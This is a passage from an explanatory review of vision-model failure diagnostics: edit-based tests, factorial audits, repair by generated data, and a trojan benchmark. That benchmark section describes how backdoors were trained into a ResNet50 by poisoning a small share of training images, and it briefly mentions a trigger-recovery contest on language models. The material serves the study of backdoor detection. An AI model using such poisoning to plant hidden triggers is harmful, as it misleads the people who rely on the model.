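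Two filters remove bad edits. The text filter drops a caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the class name, because turning "dog" into "cat" in a picture labelled "dog" would change the right answer. It also drops edits that hardly change the meaning. In a hand check of 500 captions, this filter caught 98.4% of the edits it should have removed, and 97.2% of its removals were justified. One edit it missed changed "typewriter" to "painting" in a picture whose class was "space bar".

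The image filter uses CLIP. It keeps a new picture only if, in CLIP's internal representation, the change from the old picture points in roughly the same direction as the change from the old caption to the new one. The new picture must also match the new caption better than the old one.

Prabhu and colleagues applied this to 15 ImageNet classes for which networks are known to rely on context, and obtained 781 edited images. They compared them with two other sets, one that only reconstructed the photographs and one that replaced a random word in the caption:

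| | Photographs | Reconstructions | Random word changed | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

The reconstructions pass through the generator without being edited, so they serve as the control that the study of adversarial pivotal tuning lacked. Accuracy on them is almost the same as on the photographs, so the edits, not the generator, cause the drops of 4 to 8 points.

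However, some of the edits may have removed the class. Fifteen people judged 50 of the edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% no longer show the class, a ResNet-50 that classifies them correctly is marked wrong and loses about 4 points (5% of its 80% accuracy), most of its 5.8-point drop. The method also produced more edits for some classes than for others, and the averages do not correct for this. The drops in average accuracy are therefore weak evidence of faults in the classifiers.

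The method is more useful for finding particular failure modes. For each class, the team grouped similar word changes and looked for the groups that changed the network's confidence most. The ResNet-50 became much less confident about "dog sled" when the edit turned the huskies into schnauzers, and its confidence also fell for other breeds that commonly pull sleds. It became less accurate on sunglasses when the edit turned the photograph into a painting. When the researchers applied the painting edit to all 15 classes, accuracy fell for 14 of them. The description "fails on painted sunglasses" was therefore correct but too narrow, since the network has trouble with paintings in general.

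Edits specified in words can still be entangled. Changing "woman" to "middle-aged woman" in the caption for a picture labelled "miniskirt" led the generator to change the woman's clothes as well, so the correct label might have changed too.

### Predicting the wrong answer in advance

Prabhu's team counted any loss of the right label as an error. A stricter design also specifies which wrong answer the model will give if the hypothesis is right. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, did this for vision-language models with PriVE-Bench, a set of 1,469 edited images that they compare with the originals. Each edit contradicts something that is usually true, such as the number of wings on a bird. If the picture shows a different number and the model still answers "two", it has probably relied on what it learned about birds in general. The team scored each answer as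 correct, biased (the expected wrong answer) or other:

| Model | Correct, originals | Correct, edited | Biased, edited | Other, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | 0.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% | 3.8% |

Counting was the hardest of the five subject areas. Averaged over all eight models tested, accuracy on counting fell from 83.1% to 17.0%, and 77.9% of the answers on edited images were the expected wrong ones. (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.)

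Sun and colleagues take the low share of "other" answers as a sign that the models' errors come from prior expectations rather than confusion. That inference is sound for open questions, where a confused model could give another wrong answer, such as "five". It is weaker for yes/no questions, where the only wrong answer is the biased one, so a model that guessed would give it half the time. The main test was also a deliberate stress test, because the prompt stated the usual fact before asking the question. The models might do better on the same images with an ordinary question.

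The researchers then tested whether the models failed because they could not see the edited detail. An enlarged view of the relevant region, with no hint about the answer, raised accuracy by 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and a cropped view raised it by 4.5 points for GPT-5. For the six open models, the better of the two views changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. Difficulty seeing the detail might therefore explain some of the first two models' errors but probably few of the others'. Showing the original next to the edited image helped more widely, raising accuracy for seven of the eight models by up to 11.4 points.

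Testing only the edited images can also make a model look more capable than it is. In the medical part, the team replaced the tumour region of a brain scan with the same region from another type of scan, and asked whether the region matched its surroundings. Gemma-3-12B was right on 66.8% of the edited scans, the best result of any model, but on only 31.1% of the originals. A model that usually reports a mismatch, whatever the scan shows, would also do well on the edited scans and badly on the originals.

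PriVE-Bench has no sham edits, so traces of editing could account for some of the errors. Testing models on edits of similar size that contradict nothing, such as giving the bird a different but normal colour, would show how many.

### Main effects and interactions

A test that changes one thing at a time can miss a failure that needs two changes at once. A factorial experiment tests every combination. Take the dog sleds again, with invented error rates for two breeds and two kinds of ground:

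| | Snow | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies | 10% | 14% |
| Schnauzers | 16% | 60% |

*(Invented figures.)*

The main effect of a factor is the average change it makes over all levels of the other factors. For breed, it is

$$\frac{16 + 60}{2} - \frac{10 + 14}{2} = 38 - 12 = 26 \text{ points}$$

and for ground it is $37 - 13 = 24$ points. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the other. Changing the breed adds 6 points on snow and 46 on grass, so the interaction is

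$$(60 - 14) - (16 - 10) = 40 \text{ points}$$

Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of images of huskies on snow. Changing only the breed to schnauzers adds 6 points to the error rate, and changing only the ground to grass adds 4, so a researcher might expect an error rate of 20% with both changes. The real rate is 60%. The extra 40 points are the interaction between breed and ground (textbooks often halve this number). The main effects are also misleading on their own, because neither schnauzers nor grass adds much error without the other.

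Testing every combination soon requires many tests, since ten factors with two levels each have 1,024 combinations. With a fractional factorial design, one tests only a chosen subset and can still estimate the main effects if certain interactions are small.

### Auditing a model one factor at a time

Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, applies this approach to vision models, using generators that have a separate setting for each factor, such as lighting or viewpoint. Sarkar distinguishes two types of fault. In a Type I gap, the model does badly on settings that were rare or absent in its training data, such as objects at unusual angles. In a Type II gap, the model relies on something that should not affect the answer, such as an object's position in the picture.

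The audit runs the model on images that cover the factors evenly and records its loss on each one. For every factor $j$, it groups the images by setting and computes

$$F_j = \frac{\text{variation in loss between the groups}}{\text{variation in loss within the groups}}$$

with both quantities scaled so that $F$ is about 1 when the factor has no effect. If the model does much worse on rare or unseen settings of a factor, the fault is Type I. Otherwise, if $F$ is significantly high for a factor that should not matter, the fault is Type II.

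Sarkar proposes testing five factors with only eight images and describes the plan as Resolution IV, meaning that no interaction between two factors can be mistaken for a main effect. The plan in the appendix does not meet that standard. With each setting coded as +1 or −1, it sets the fourth factor to the product of the first two, so an interaction between those two cannot be distinguished from a main effect of the fourth. The reported experiments avoid this problem because they use hundreds or thousands of evenly spread images.

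The first experiment used dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that vary in size, orientation and position. Sarkar trained a small network to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart, and planted two faults in the training data. Squares appeared only on the left, ellipses only in the middle and hearts only on the right, and all shapes appeared in only 5 of the 40 orientations. The network scored 100% on these training images and 49.9% on evenly spread ones.

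| Factor | Planted fault | $F$ before retraining | $F$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Type I | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| Horizontal position | Type II | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Size | none | 5.8 | 26.3 |
| Vertical position | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The audit clearly found the orientation fault. Its result for position is surprisingly weak, given that the training data linked shape and position perfectly. The position score is statistically significant but lower than the score for size, which had no planted fault. By the study's own rule, size should also count as a Type II gap, but the results table doesn't flag it.

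The position score is low because the shortcut is an interaction between shape and position. A network that used only position would correctly classify squares on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and get everything else wrong. At each position it would get one shape in three right, so its average loss would be the same everywhere and $F$ for position would be about 1. Testing position alone would therefore miss the shortcut, whereas testing shape and position together would reveal it. The real network scored above one in three, so it must have used the shapes to some extent. Sarkar acknowledges that the audit covers only single factors and may need extending where interactions are strong. Because the audit can miss interactions, the fall from 2.1 to 1.0 after retraining is not good evidence that the shortcut has gone.

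Retraining on 3,000 images aimed at the two faults raised accuracy to 79.0%. Retraining on 3,000 images drawn at random from the full range of settings raised it to 82.4%, and domain randomisation, a standard way of varying all the settings broadly, raised it to 85.1%. The study treats the last two methods as ideal reference points, but anyone with such a generator could produce the same images without an audit. The audit was therefore not needed to fix this failure, although it helped to explain it.

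### Dense prediction and imperfect generators

In dense prediction, a model labels every pixel instead of the whole picture. Sarkar trained a network to outline objects in 500 computer-drawn scenes that varied only in the objects' material. The direction and strength of the lighting, the background, the camera angle and the object overlap stayed fixed. On scenes where all of these factors varied, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.948 out of 1. Background complexity scored highest in the audit, at 89.8, followed by lighting strength at 10.3.

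The network's failure on complex backgrounds is better described as a lack of coverage in the training data than as a shortcut, the study's term for it. All the training scenes had plain backgrounds, so the background could not have helped the network predict the labels. The two types of fault are evidently not easy to separate in practice.

One version of the retraining added a penalty whenever the network's internal features differed between two scenes that were identical except for one irrelevant factor. The score for background fell to 9.8, but the score for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that the network replaced one irrelevant cue with another. However, the overlap was 0.998 by then, so very little error remained. Because $F$ is a ratio, it can be very high even when the differences between groups are tiny, if the variation within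 them is smaller still. The score of 134.5 therefore does not mean camera angle caused large errors. Without the penalty, the same data gave an overlap of 0.9995, and randomly chosen scenes gave 1.000.

The third experiment tested what happens when the generator's settings are entangled, so that changing one also changes another. In one version of a program that draws coloured shapes, the "rough" style also made objects 30% larger and the "sketchy" style made them 21% smaller. Compared with a version without this defect, the score for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the score for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. Sarkar concludes that the audit can detect entanglement. But the score for shape also fell, from 8.7 to 4.6, although style did not affect shape. An auditor would also rarely have a perfect generator for comparison. With only the entangled version, a score of 7.1 would look like the network's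 sensitivity to style, just as the effect of an edit that lengthens hair can look like gender bias.

All three experiments used programs that draw simple images from exact settings. Diffusion models make more realistic pictures but, as Sarkar notes, separate the factors less cleanly. One approach to this problem is the diffusion autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a photograph into a short code, and a diffusion model rebuilds the photograph from that code, so changing the code edits the photograph. The encoder produces the code in a single pass, whereas adversarial pivotal tuning needs a separate search for each image, so large sets of edits become practical. A disentangled version is trained so that each part of the code controls one factor. As with the edited faces, somebody still has to check that the other factors stayed the same.

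### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

If a model fails on red-haired people because it saw too few of them, training it on more should help. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFix*, turned this idea into a repair method. Their main task was to decide whether a person in a CelebA photograph is wearing lipstick. One model proposes attributes such as hair colour, and another records them for every photograph. The program then flags a group $S$ within the validation set $D$ if the group is both rare and difficult:

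$$|S| < 0.05\,|D| \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Acc}(S) < \text{Acc}(D) - 0.01$$

For a ResNet-18, the flagged attributes included red hair, brown skin and a sad expression. Stable Diffusion redrew training photographs with these attributes, guided by the outlines of the originals, and each new picture kept the original's lipstick label. A vision-language model then checked the attributes and the label, and about 70% to 80% of the pictures passed. In one failed edit, the background turned red instead of the hair. Adding 1,000 of these pictures to the 80,000 training photographs raised accuracy from 90.7% to 91.7%. An earlier method that generated images from prompts alone and did not check them reached 90.9%.

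Extra data can help for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, so the most informative result compares two kinds of extra data. For a network with CLIP's design, yellow hair and red hair were both rare, but only yellow hair met the condition for low accuracy. Adding yellow-haired images raised accuracy on yellow-haired people by 5.1 points, while adding red-haired images lowered accuracy on red-haired people by 0.8 points. If more images of a rare group always helped that group, accuracy should have risen in both cases.

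The selection procedure alone could produce part of this pattern. Xu and colleagues used the same validation photographs to find the weak groups and to score the repair. A group's low accuracy may be partly due to chance in one training run, in which case retraining would tend to raise it regardless of which images were added. Yellow hair was chosen for its low accuracy and red hair was not, so this effect would tend to raise accuracy only for yellow hair.

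The one-point threshold is also small for groups of this size. The validation set has 621 red-haired people, and a group that size whose true accuracy was average would score at least a point below average by chance about one time in five. The paper gives the ResNet-18's accuracy on red-haired people as 89.0% in one place and 90.0% in another, and with the second figure the program would not have flagged them. After the team added 10,000 images, accuracy on this group rose by 1.45 points, which is eight or nine more people classified correctly, while overall accuracy rose by 1.0 point.

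The choice of attribute made little difference to overall accuracy. With 10,000 added images, accuracy was 91.6% for red hair, 91.5% for brown skin, 91.8% for a sad expression, and 91.7% for all three together. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from adding redrawn faces of any kind. The gains on ten classes of ImageNet objects look more specific to the targeted attributes. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on pink objects and 9.8 points on fabric ones, compared with 2.3 points overall, and did not change on objects in front of rocks, which the team had not targeted. But a flagged group could contain at most 130 of the 2,600 validation photographs, so these gains represent at most about six more pink objects and a dozen more fabric ones classified correctly.

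A successful repair shows that the new images contained something the model had lacked, but not necessarily the attribute in the diagnosis, because redrawn pictures also differ from the old ones in other ways. It may not even show that the model has improved on photographs. Wiles and colleagues retrained a vision transformer on generated images that had fooled it, and its accuracy on other such images rose from 5.6% to 88.1%. As with retraining on images from adversarial pivotal tuning, part of the gain may come from the model adapting to the generator's images. A failed repair is equally hard to interpret, because the diagnosis could be right and the new images poor.

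A better test would find the weak groups on one set of photographs and measure the repair on another. It would also retrain the model several times on pictures redrawn for the flagged attribute, and several times on the same number of pictures redrawn for an attribute that was not flagged. If only the pictures redrawn for the flagged attribute reduced errors on the flagged group, the diagnosis would have much stronger support.

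## Tests on models with implanted faults

A successful repair is only indirect evidence for a diagnosis. A direct test would compare the diagnosis with a list of the model's faults, but nobody has such a list for an ordinary network. Researchers can check a reported fault, for instance by pasting other cats next to other envelopes, but they cannot count the faults a method missed. For most of the 5,000 pairs of similar classes, SNAFUE found no patch that worked at least half the time. Those pairs may have no such weakness, or the search may have missed it.

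Researchers can test a diagnostic by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether the diagnostic finds it. A trojan is a fault deliberately trained into a model so that a chosen trigger causes a chosen error, such as the label "bullfrog" whenever a smiley face appears. Sarkar's planted faults in dSprites and the biased age classifier that Luo and colleagues trained served the same purpose, but each mainly tested the researchers' own method. In 2023, Casper and colleagues created a shared test by planting 12 trojans in one network, and ran nine methods on it.

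### How the trojans were trained in

The team altered or relabelled a few of ImageNet's training photographs, drawing the wrong labels at random from the 1,000 classes. They then trained a ResNet50 for two more passes through the full training set.

| Type | Trigger and resulting label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | smiley face: bullfrog; clownfish: albatross; green star on a wallet: orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf: goose | 92% to 98% |
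| Style | jaguar: vizsla; elephant skin: ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank: ruler; wood grain on a ladle: capuchin | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | fork: cicada; apple: bucket; sandwich: cellphone; donut: spoonbill | 31% to 43% |

For the patch trojans, Casper and colleagues pasted a picture of 64 by 64 pixels into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. They varied the patch's colours, added noise and blurred its edges so that the network would not just learn to react to a sharp edge. The style trojans, inserted at the same rate, used style transfer, which redraws one picture in the colours and textures of another. The natural-object trojans used unedited photographs. For example, a detection program found photographs that already contained a fork, and the team relabelled fork photographs as "cicada", which changed about one in every 1,500 training images. The team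 thinks this type may be the most realistic, because networks learn to associate forks with food in much the same way.

Four of the triggers work only on one source class. To train the network to respond to a green star only on wallets, the team also added the star to one image of another class for every wallet image they altered, and left the label of that other image unchanged.

The strength of the natural-object trojans seems to depend on details of training. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) reported that all but one of these trojans fooled the network at least half the time.

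Accuracy on clean validation photographs fell by 2.9 points. The network's eight trojans triggered by natural objects, including four that the team kept secret for a later competition, explain little of this drop. If each trigger appears in one in 1,500 validation photographs, as in training, the eight together cause errors on about 0.2% of the photographs. Most of the drop presumably comes from the extra training in general, so the network may have acquired other faults that nobody has documented.

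By the same arithmetic, about 33 validation photographs would contain forks, and the network would label about ten of them "cicada". Casper and colleagues argue that a dataset can reveal a trojan only if it already contains the trigger. An ordinary test set would therefore not reveal the patch and style trojans, but someone who sorted the validation errors carefully might well find the fork trojan.

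### Which triggers people recognised

Each method produced 100 pictures per trojan, and the team kept the ten that scored best on that method's objective. Three of the nine methods were SNAFUE, the semantic-feature attack and a new version of that attack. The new version adjusts the generator's weights instead of its internal values. Another method optimised a patch pixel by pixel. TABOR, a method from security research, searches for a small trigger that produces the target label.

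The other four were forms of feature visualisation, which optimises a picture to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Two of them used the output for the target class. The other two used ten neurons in the last layer before the output, chosen by doubling each neuron's value and measuring how much the target's score rose. Because that score is a weighted sum, doubling neuron $i$ raises the score of class $k$ by

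$$\Delta l_k = w_{k,i}\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's value and $w_{k,i}$ is its weight. In each pair, one form built the picture from waves (a Fourier representation) and the other had a small network draw it (called a CPPN).

The team then surveyed 1,000 people. For each of the nine methods, 100 people saw only that method's pictures, and the remaining 100 saw pictures from all nine. Each person saw ten pictures per trojan, or ninety in the combined survey, and chose which of eight options the pictures resembled. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The averages below for each trojan type are calculated from the published scores for individual trojans.

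| Method | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic-feature attack | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Same, generator retuned | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Target class, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixel-level patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Target class, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
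| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

No method helped people choose correctly more than half the time, largely because of the style triggers. Excluding those, the semantic-feature attack scored 65%, and SNAFUE and the best form of feature visualisation each scored 53%. With only 12 trojans, the order of the leading methods is uncertain. The semantic-feature attack beat SNAFUE by 9 points on average, with a standard error of about 6.

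Methods that look similar on average often succeeded on different trojans. With the semantic-feature attack, 98% of people identified the fork, but only 1% did with the version that used a retuned generator. For each of the eight patch and natural-object trojans, at least one method led 69% or more of people to the right answer. These best scores average 89%, but someone diagnosing an unknown fault would not know which method to trust. When people saw the pictures from all the methods at once, only 70% answered correctly on these eight. For the strawberry, 69% answered correctly using the retuned generator's pictures alone and 35% using the full set, so the misleading pictures seem to have outweighed the useful ones.

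The benchmark offers mixed evidence on whether a search needs to include the source image, as the earlier work on semantic features suggested it does. The green star affects the model only when it appears on wallets, yet 73% of people identified it from feature visualisation, which uses no source image, compared with 37% from the semantic-feature attack. For the strawberry, the semantic-feature attack did better, with 10% identifying it compared with 1% from feature visualisation.

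Casper and colleagues suggest that visualising inner neurons did worse because a network usually recognises a trigger through many neurons together, and the chosen neurons also respond to irrelevant things. The way they chose neurons may also have contributed, because they averaged $w_{k,i}\, a_i$ over validation images. These images rarely contain the trigger, so a neuron that responds only to the trigger would have seemed unimportant.

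A score above the 12.5% expected by chance does not always mean that a method worked. TABOR's pictures look like noise, yet 45% of the 100 people asked chose the correct answer, jellybeans. That is far too many to be luck, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise looked more like jellybeans than like the other options. Running each method on the original ResNet50, without trojans, and asking people the same questions would give a better baseline.

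### Grading by CLIP

The surveys were expensive, so Casper and colleagues also tried using CLIP in place of people. For each picture, CLIP produced confidence scores across the eight options. The highest average confidence in the correct option for any method was 21%, less than half the best human score. If the published chart lists the methods in the same order for CLIP as for people, the semantic-feature attack, which helped people most, came last with 6%, and a researcher who relied on CLIP would have rejected it.

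For the sandwich trojan, CLIP gave "sandwich" more than 60% confidence on the pictures from five of the nine methods, but only three methods led most people to that answer. One possible reason is that CLIP favours that word whenever a picture is unclear, just as people may have favoured jellybeans. CLIP also judged pictures one at a time, while people could look for what ten of them had in common.

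### Saliency maps

A saliency method marks the pixels that most influenced a model's answer on a given image. Casper and colleagues tested 16 such methods on a ResNet50 and a VGG-19, an older convolutional network, both implanted with the patch trojans. They used 100 images that already contained a trigger and measured how well each method's map correlated with the trigger's true location. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using the network.

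Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods did modestly better than it on average. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the output changes, so it is a simple test with constructed images. It is well suited to a single compact patch, but the researchers note that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and groups of features.

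The result also depends on the measure. The earlier version of the study used the average pixel difference between the map and the true location. By that measure most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but most lost to a blank map. The patch covers

$$\frac{64^2}{224^2} \approx 8\%$$

of the image, so a blank map is right about the other 92%, and a method that faintly marks many pixels loses to it. Neither measure tests whether a person would have noticed the trigger. A map that highlighted only the smiley face's eyes would score poorly and still be enough.

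For this reason, one cannot directly compare the saliency scores with the survey results. The stronger argument against saliency maps here is that they need an image that already contains the trigger. A user who has a photograph with a smiley face on it, labelled "bullfrog", may be able to identify the trigger without a map.

### Guessing without options

Multiple choice makes the task easier because the right answer is always among the options. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report the results of a competition with two challenges, built on the benchmark. The first kept the eight-option survey, and entrants had to beat the 49% that people scored using all nine methods together. A team led by Yun set a new record by developing the attack further with a retuned generator. Style triggers remained hard to find for every entry.

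In the second challenge, entrants had to name the triggers of the four secret trojans with no options to choose from. The rules, in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, allowed any method but only one guess per trojan. Five teams took part:

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower, 24%) | Carrot (drum, 32%) | Chair (coho salmon, 18%) | Potted plant (punching bag, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun's team) | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
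| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | *Christmas tree* |
| FEUD | spoon | *basket* | chair | potted plant |
| SNAFUE | spoon | *barrel* | *white dog* | *boxing gloves* |

*(The headings give the trigger, the wrong label and the success rate. Italics mark wrong guesses.)*

Prototype Generation is a form of feature visualisation that optimises an image's pixels directly. FEUD optimises a rough trigger, uses CLIP to describe it in words, and then uses a diffusion model to turn the trigger and its description into a realistic picture.

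In the survey, people using SNAFUE's pictures got 77% of answers about natural objects right, but here the entrant who used SNAFUE named only one of the four triggers. Part of the difference may be because the survey gave people options to choose from. The secret trojans were also slightly weaker on average, and one entrant and four trojans are a small sample. Yun's team named all four triggers, so naming them without options is feasible, at least for experts with months to work on it.

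Both entries with a perfect score had help of another kind. TextCAVs converts a word $c$ into a direction $v_c$ among the network's internal values and measures how strongly that direction raises the score of class $k$:

$$S_{c,k} = v_c \cdot \nabla_h\, l_k$$

Here $h$ stands for the internal values. The program calculates this for a long list of words, both in the network with trojans and in an ordinary ImageNet network, and ranks the words by the difference. Yun's team also compared the two networks' predictions. Comparing the networks works for trojans because the ordinary network doesn't have them, but it would not work for the envelopes and cats, since that fault is in the ordinary network itself. It could still help someone who has fine-tuned a trusted model and wants to know what changed.

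### From implanted faults to real ones

Trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, and Casper and colleagues say that finding them may be much easier than finding real bugs. The patch trojans are clearly that strong, but the natural-object trojans are closer to real faults. Their success rates, from 18% to 43%, are comparable to the rate of the strongest failure that Wiles and colleagues confirmed in photographs, in which networks labelled 22% of jeeps in snow "snowplow". Most of the other failures they confirmed had rates below 5%.

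Within the benchmark, however, stronger trojans were not easier to find. People did best on the natural objects, which had the weakest associations, and worst on the styles, which had some of the strongest. The two weakest secret trojans were the spoon, which all five entrants found, and the chair, which four found. A likely reason is that the methods can easily produce a picture of a fork or a spoon, but most of them build a local patch, while a style changes the whole image. People may also be unable to recognise the styles at all. Nobody seems to have tested this by showing participants images with the true style and asking the same question.

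Casper and colleagues conclude that failure on the benchmark may not be strong evidence against a method, partly on the grounds that trojans are easy to find. But if trojans are easier to find than real faults, failure is stronger evidence against a method, because a method that misses trojans is likely to miss real faults too. Success is then weaker evidence that the method can find real faults. The small number of trojans and the limited range of types are better reasons for caution.

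The benchmark also gives the methods the target class and, where it matters, the source class, which an auditor would not know. An auditor would have to search up to 1,000 target classes, and every search would return ten pictures whether or not there was a fault. The study ran no searches on classes without a trojan, so it did not measure how often the methods raise false alarms.

In the SNAFUE paper, Casper and colleagues list four trojan triggers among the candidate photographs, which raises a separate doubt about SNAFUE's survey scores. If the triggers were present during the survey experiment, SNAFUE could have found a patch trigger by returning the trigger itself. Even if all four of its patch scores were zero, its average would fall only from 39% to 29%, and its high scores on natural objects would not change. The later paper describes the run with the triggers as a separate version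 of the experiment, so the triggers probably did not raise the survey scores.

That separate run measures how often SNAFUE misses a fault when the answer is in its collection. SNAFUE returned the true trigger among its ten patches in only two of the four cases. Its filter, which drops photographs that the network associates with the target class, may have caused the misses. A network trained to label any image containing a smiley face as "bullfrog" may well do the same when the smiley face is the whole picture. The filter could therefore remove the triggers that work on any image.

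Some wrong guesses in the competition may also describe real faults. SNAFUE's answer for "punching bag" was boxing gloves, which a network could easily have learned to associate with punching bags from ordinary photographs. The competition counted this as an error because nobody had planted it. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar trouble in a contest on language models. Entrants struggled to tell intended triggers from unintended ones, and found it much easier to produce the planted output than to recover the planted trigger. Grading would be fairer if judges pasted each wrong guess into new images and checked whether the label changed.

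Other trojan competitions have mostly set different tasks. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), the TrojAI series, which the US standards institute NIST ran from 2020 to 2024, included image classifiers and object detectors, but teams had to detect trojans or reduce their effects. In a 2023 competition, teams had to repair poisoned image classifiers. Entrants in the paper's own competition, held in 2025, had to identify triggers, but in models that forecast time series. All the survey results above come from one ResNet50, so they do not show how well these methods would find a trojan in a vision transformer or a vision-language model.

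## Comparison with standard benchmarks

The trojan benchmark grades diagnostics, whereas most benchmarks in computer vision grade models. Such a benchmark estimates how often a model errs on a fixed set of images. For $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the error rate of a classifier $f$ is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. A diagnostic search looks for one describable change that causes errors. If $T$ is the collection of changes it can make, such as "add a traffic light", a successful search shows that there is a $t$ in $T$ with

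$$P\big(f(t(x)) \neq y\big) - P\big(f(x) \neq y\big) \geq \delta$$

Here $x$ is a random image of the source class $y$, people still see $y$ after the change, and $\delta$ is the smallest increase worth reporting. Many attacks show only that the classifier is wrong for at least one image and one change.

The benchmark averages over images, while the search depends on the worst change it can find. A model can therefore do well on one and badly on the other, as in this invented case:

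| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 50,000 test photographs | 10% | 25% |
| Errors on bees | 10% | 25% |
| Errors on bees with a traffic light added | 80% | 30% |

*(Invented figures.)*

Network A scores 15 points higher than Network B on the benchmark, but adding a traffic light to an image of a bee raises A's error rate by 70 points and B's by only 5. This fault hardly affects A's benchmark score if few of the test photographs show bees near traffic lights. Which network is better depends on how often bees appear near traffic lights where someone will use it, and neither the benchmark score nor the increase in error rate measures that.

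At 80% accuracy, a benchmark score on 50,000 photographs has a standard error of only 0.18 percentage points. A search for failures on constructed images, however, makes a model look worse by chance as it tries more changes. Suppose a model errs on 10% of images regardless of how they are changed, and a search tests 200 harmless changes on 50 images each. There is about an 85% chance that at least one change will show an error rate of 22% or more. A fair comparison of two models therefore needs the same search effort for both, and new images to retest any failures the search finds.

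### What the main fixed tests sample

ImageNet's validation photographs come from the same kind of web search as its training photographs, so they mostly show objects in their usual settings. Many of the labels are also wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set with seven trained annotators, who could consult several models' suggestions. They found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, 33.3% of the images show more than one class, and 3.8% show no ImageNet class.

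With the new labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for conventionally trained classifiers but by 5% to 6% for multimodal language models. One likely reason is that the classifiers had learned the dataset's labelling patterns as well as its objects. The new scoring is more lenient because it accepts any of an image's valid labels. Volkov and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the new and old scores directly. They also found that the errors carry over into test sets derived from ImageNet.

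Four of these derived sets are in common use. ImageNet-C applies 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather effect and digital distortion to the validation photographs, each at five strengths. It measures sensitivity to poor image quality but leaves every object in place. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and similar pictures of 200 ImageNet classes. These differ from photographs in overall style, so they are a weak test of how a model handles an odd combination of objects in a photograph.

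ImageNet-A consists of web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. It therefore samples the weaknesses of one old network, and a newer model's low score partly reflects how much it resembles that network. ObjectNet comes closest to a designed experiment. Almost 6,000 workers photographed objects, mainly household ones, in their own homes, with the background, rotation and viewpoint set at random. But all three factors change at once, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *ImageNet-E* that the photographs also differ from ImageNet's in other ways, so it is hard to tell what caused a drop in accuracy.

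Scores on these tests have improved a great deal. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a ResNet50 loses 56.5% of its accuracy on ImageNet-R, compared with 4.0% for the larger version of SigLIP 2, a recent model trained on pictures and text from the web. On ImageNet-C, the average loss was 39.3% for the ResNet50 and 9.6% for DINOv2-G, the largest of a family trained on unlabelled images. Some distortions still reduce accuracy, and *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that glass blur lowers CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%.

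### Fixed sets of edited and generated images

A fixed test can also consist of constructed images, so that everyone tests on the same pictures and the makers control what changes. For ImageNet-E, Li and colleagues took 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals and made 11 versions of each. They cut out the animal, filled the hole, and used a diffusion model to blend the animal into a new background or back into the old one at another size, position or angle. One of the 11 versions is a sham edit, which adds noise to the photograph and then removes the noise. The table gives accuracy on the originals and the percentage points lost after some of the edits.

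| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original photographs | 92.7% | 96.4% | 80.0% |
| Sham edit | −2.0 | −0.7 | −4.9 |
| More complex background | −13.4 | −4.9 | −15.3 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the image | −21.3 | −9.5 | −25.3 |
| Shrunk and moved | −26.5 | −12.4 | −28.9 |
| Rotated | −25.1 | −13.0 | −21.6 |

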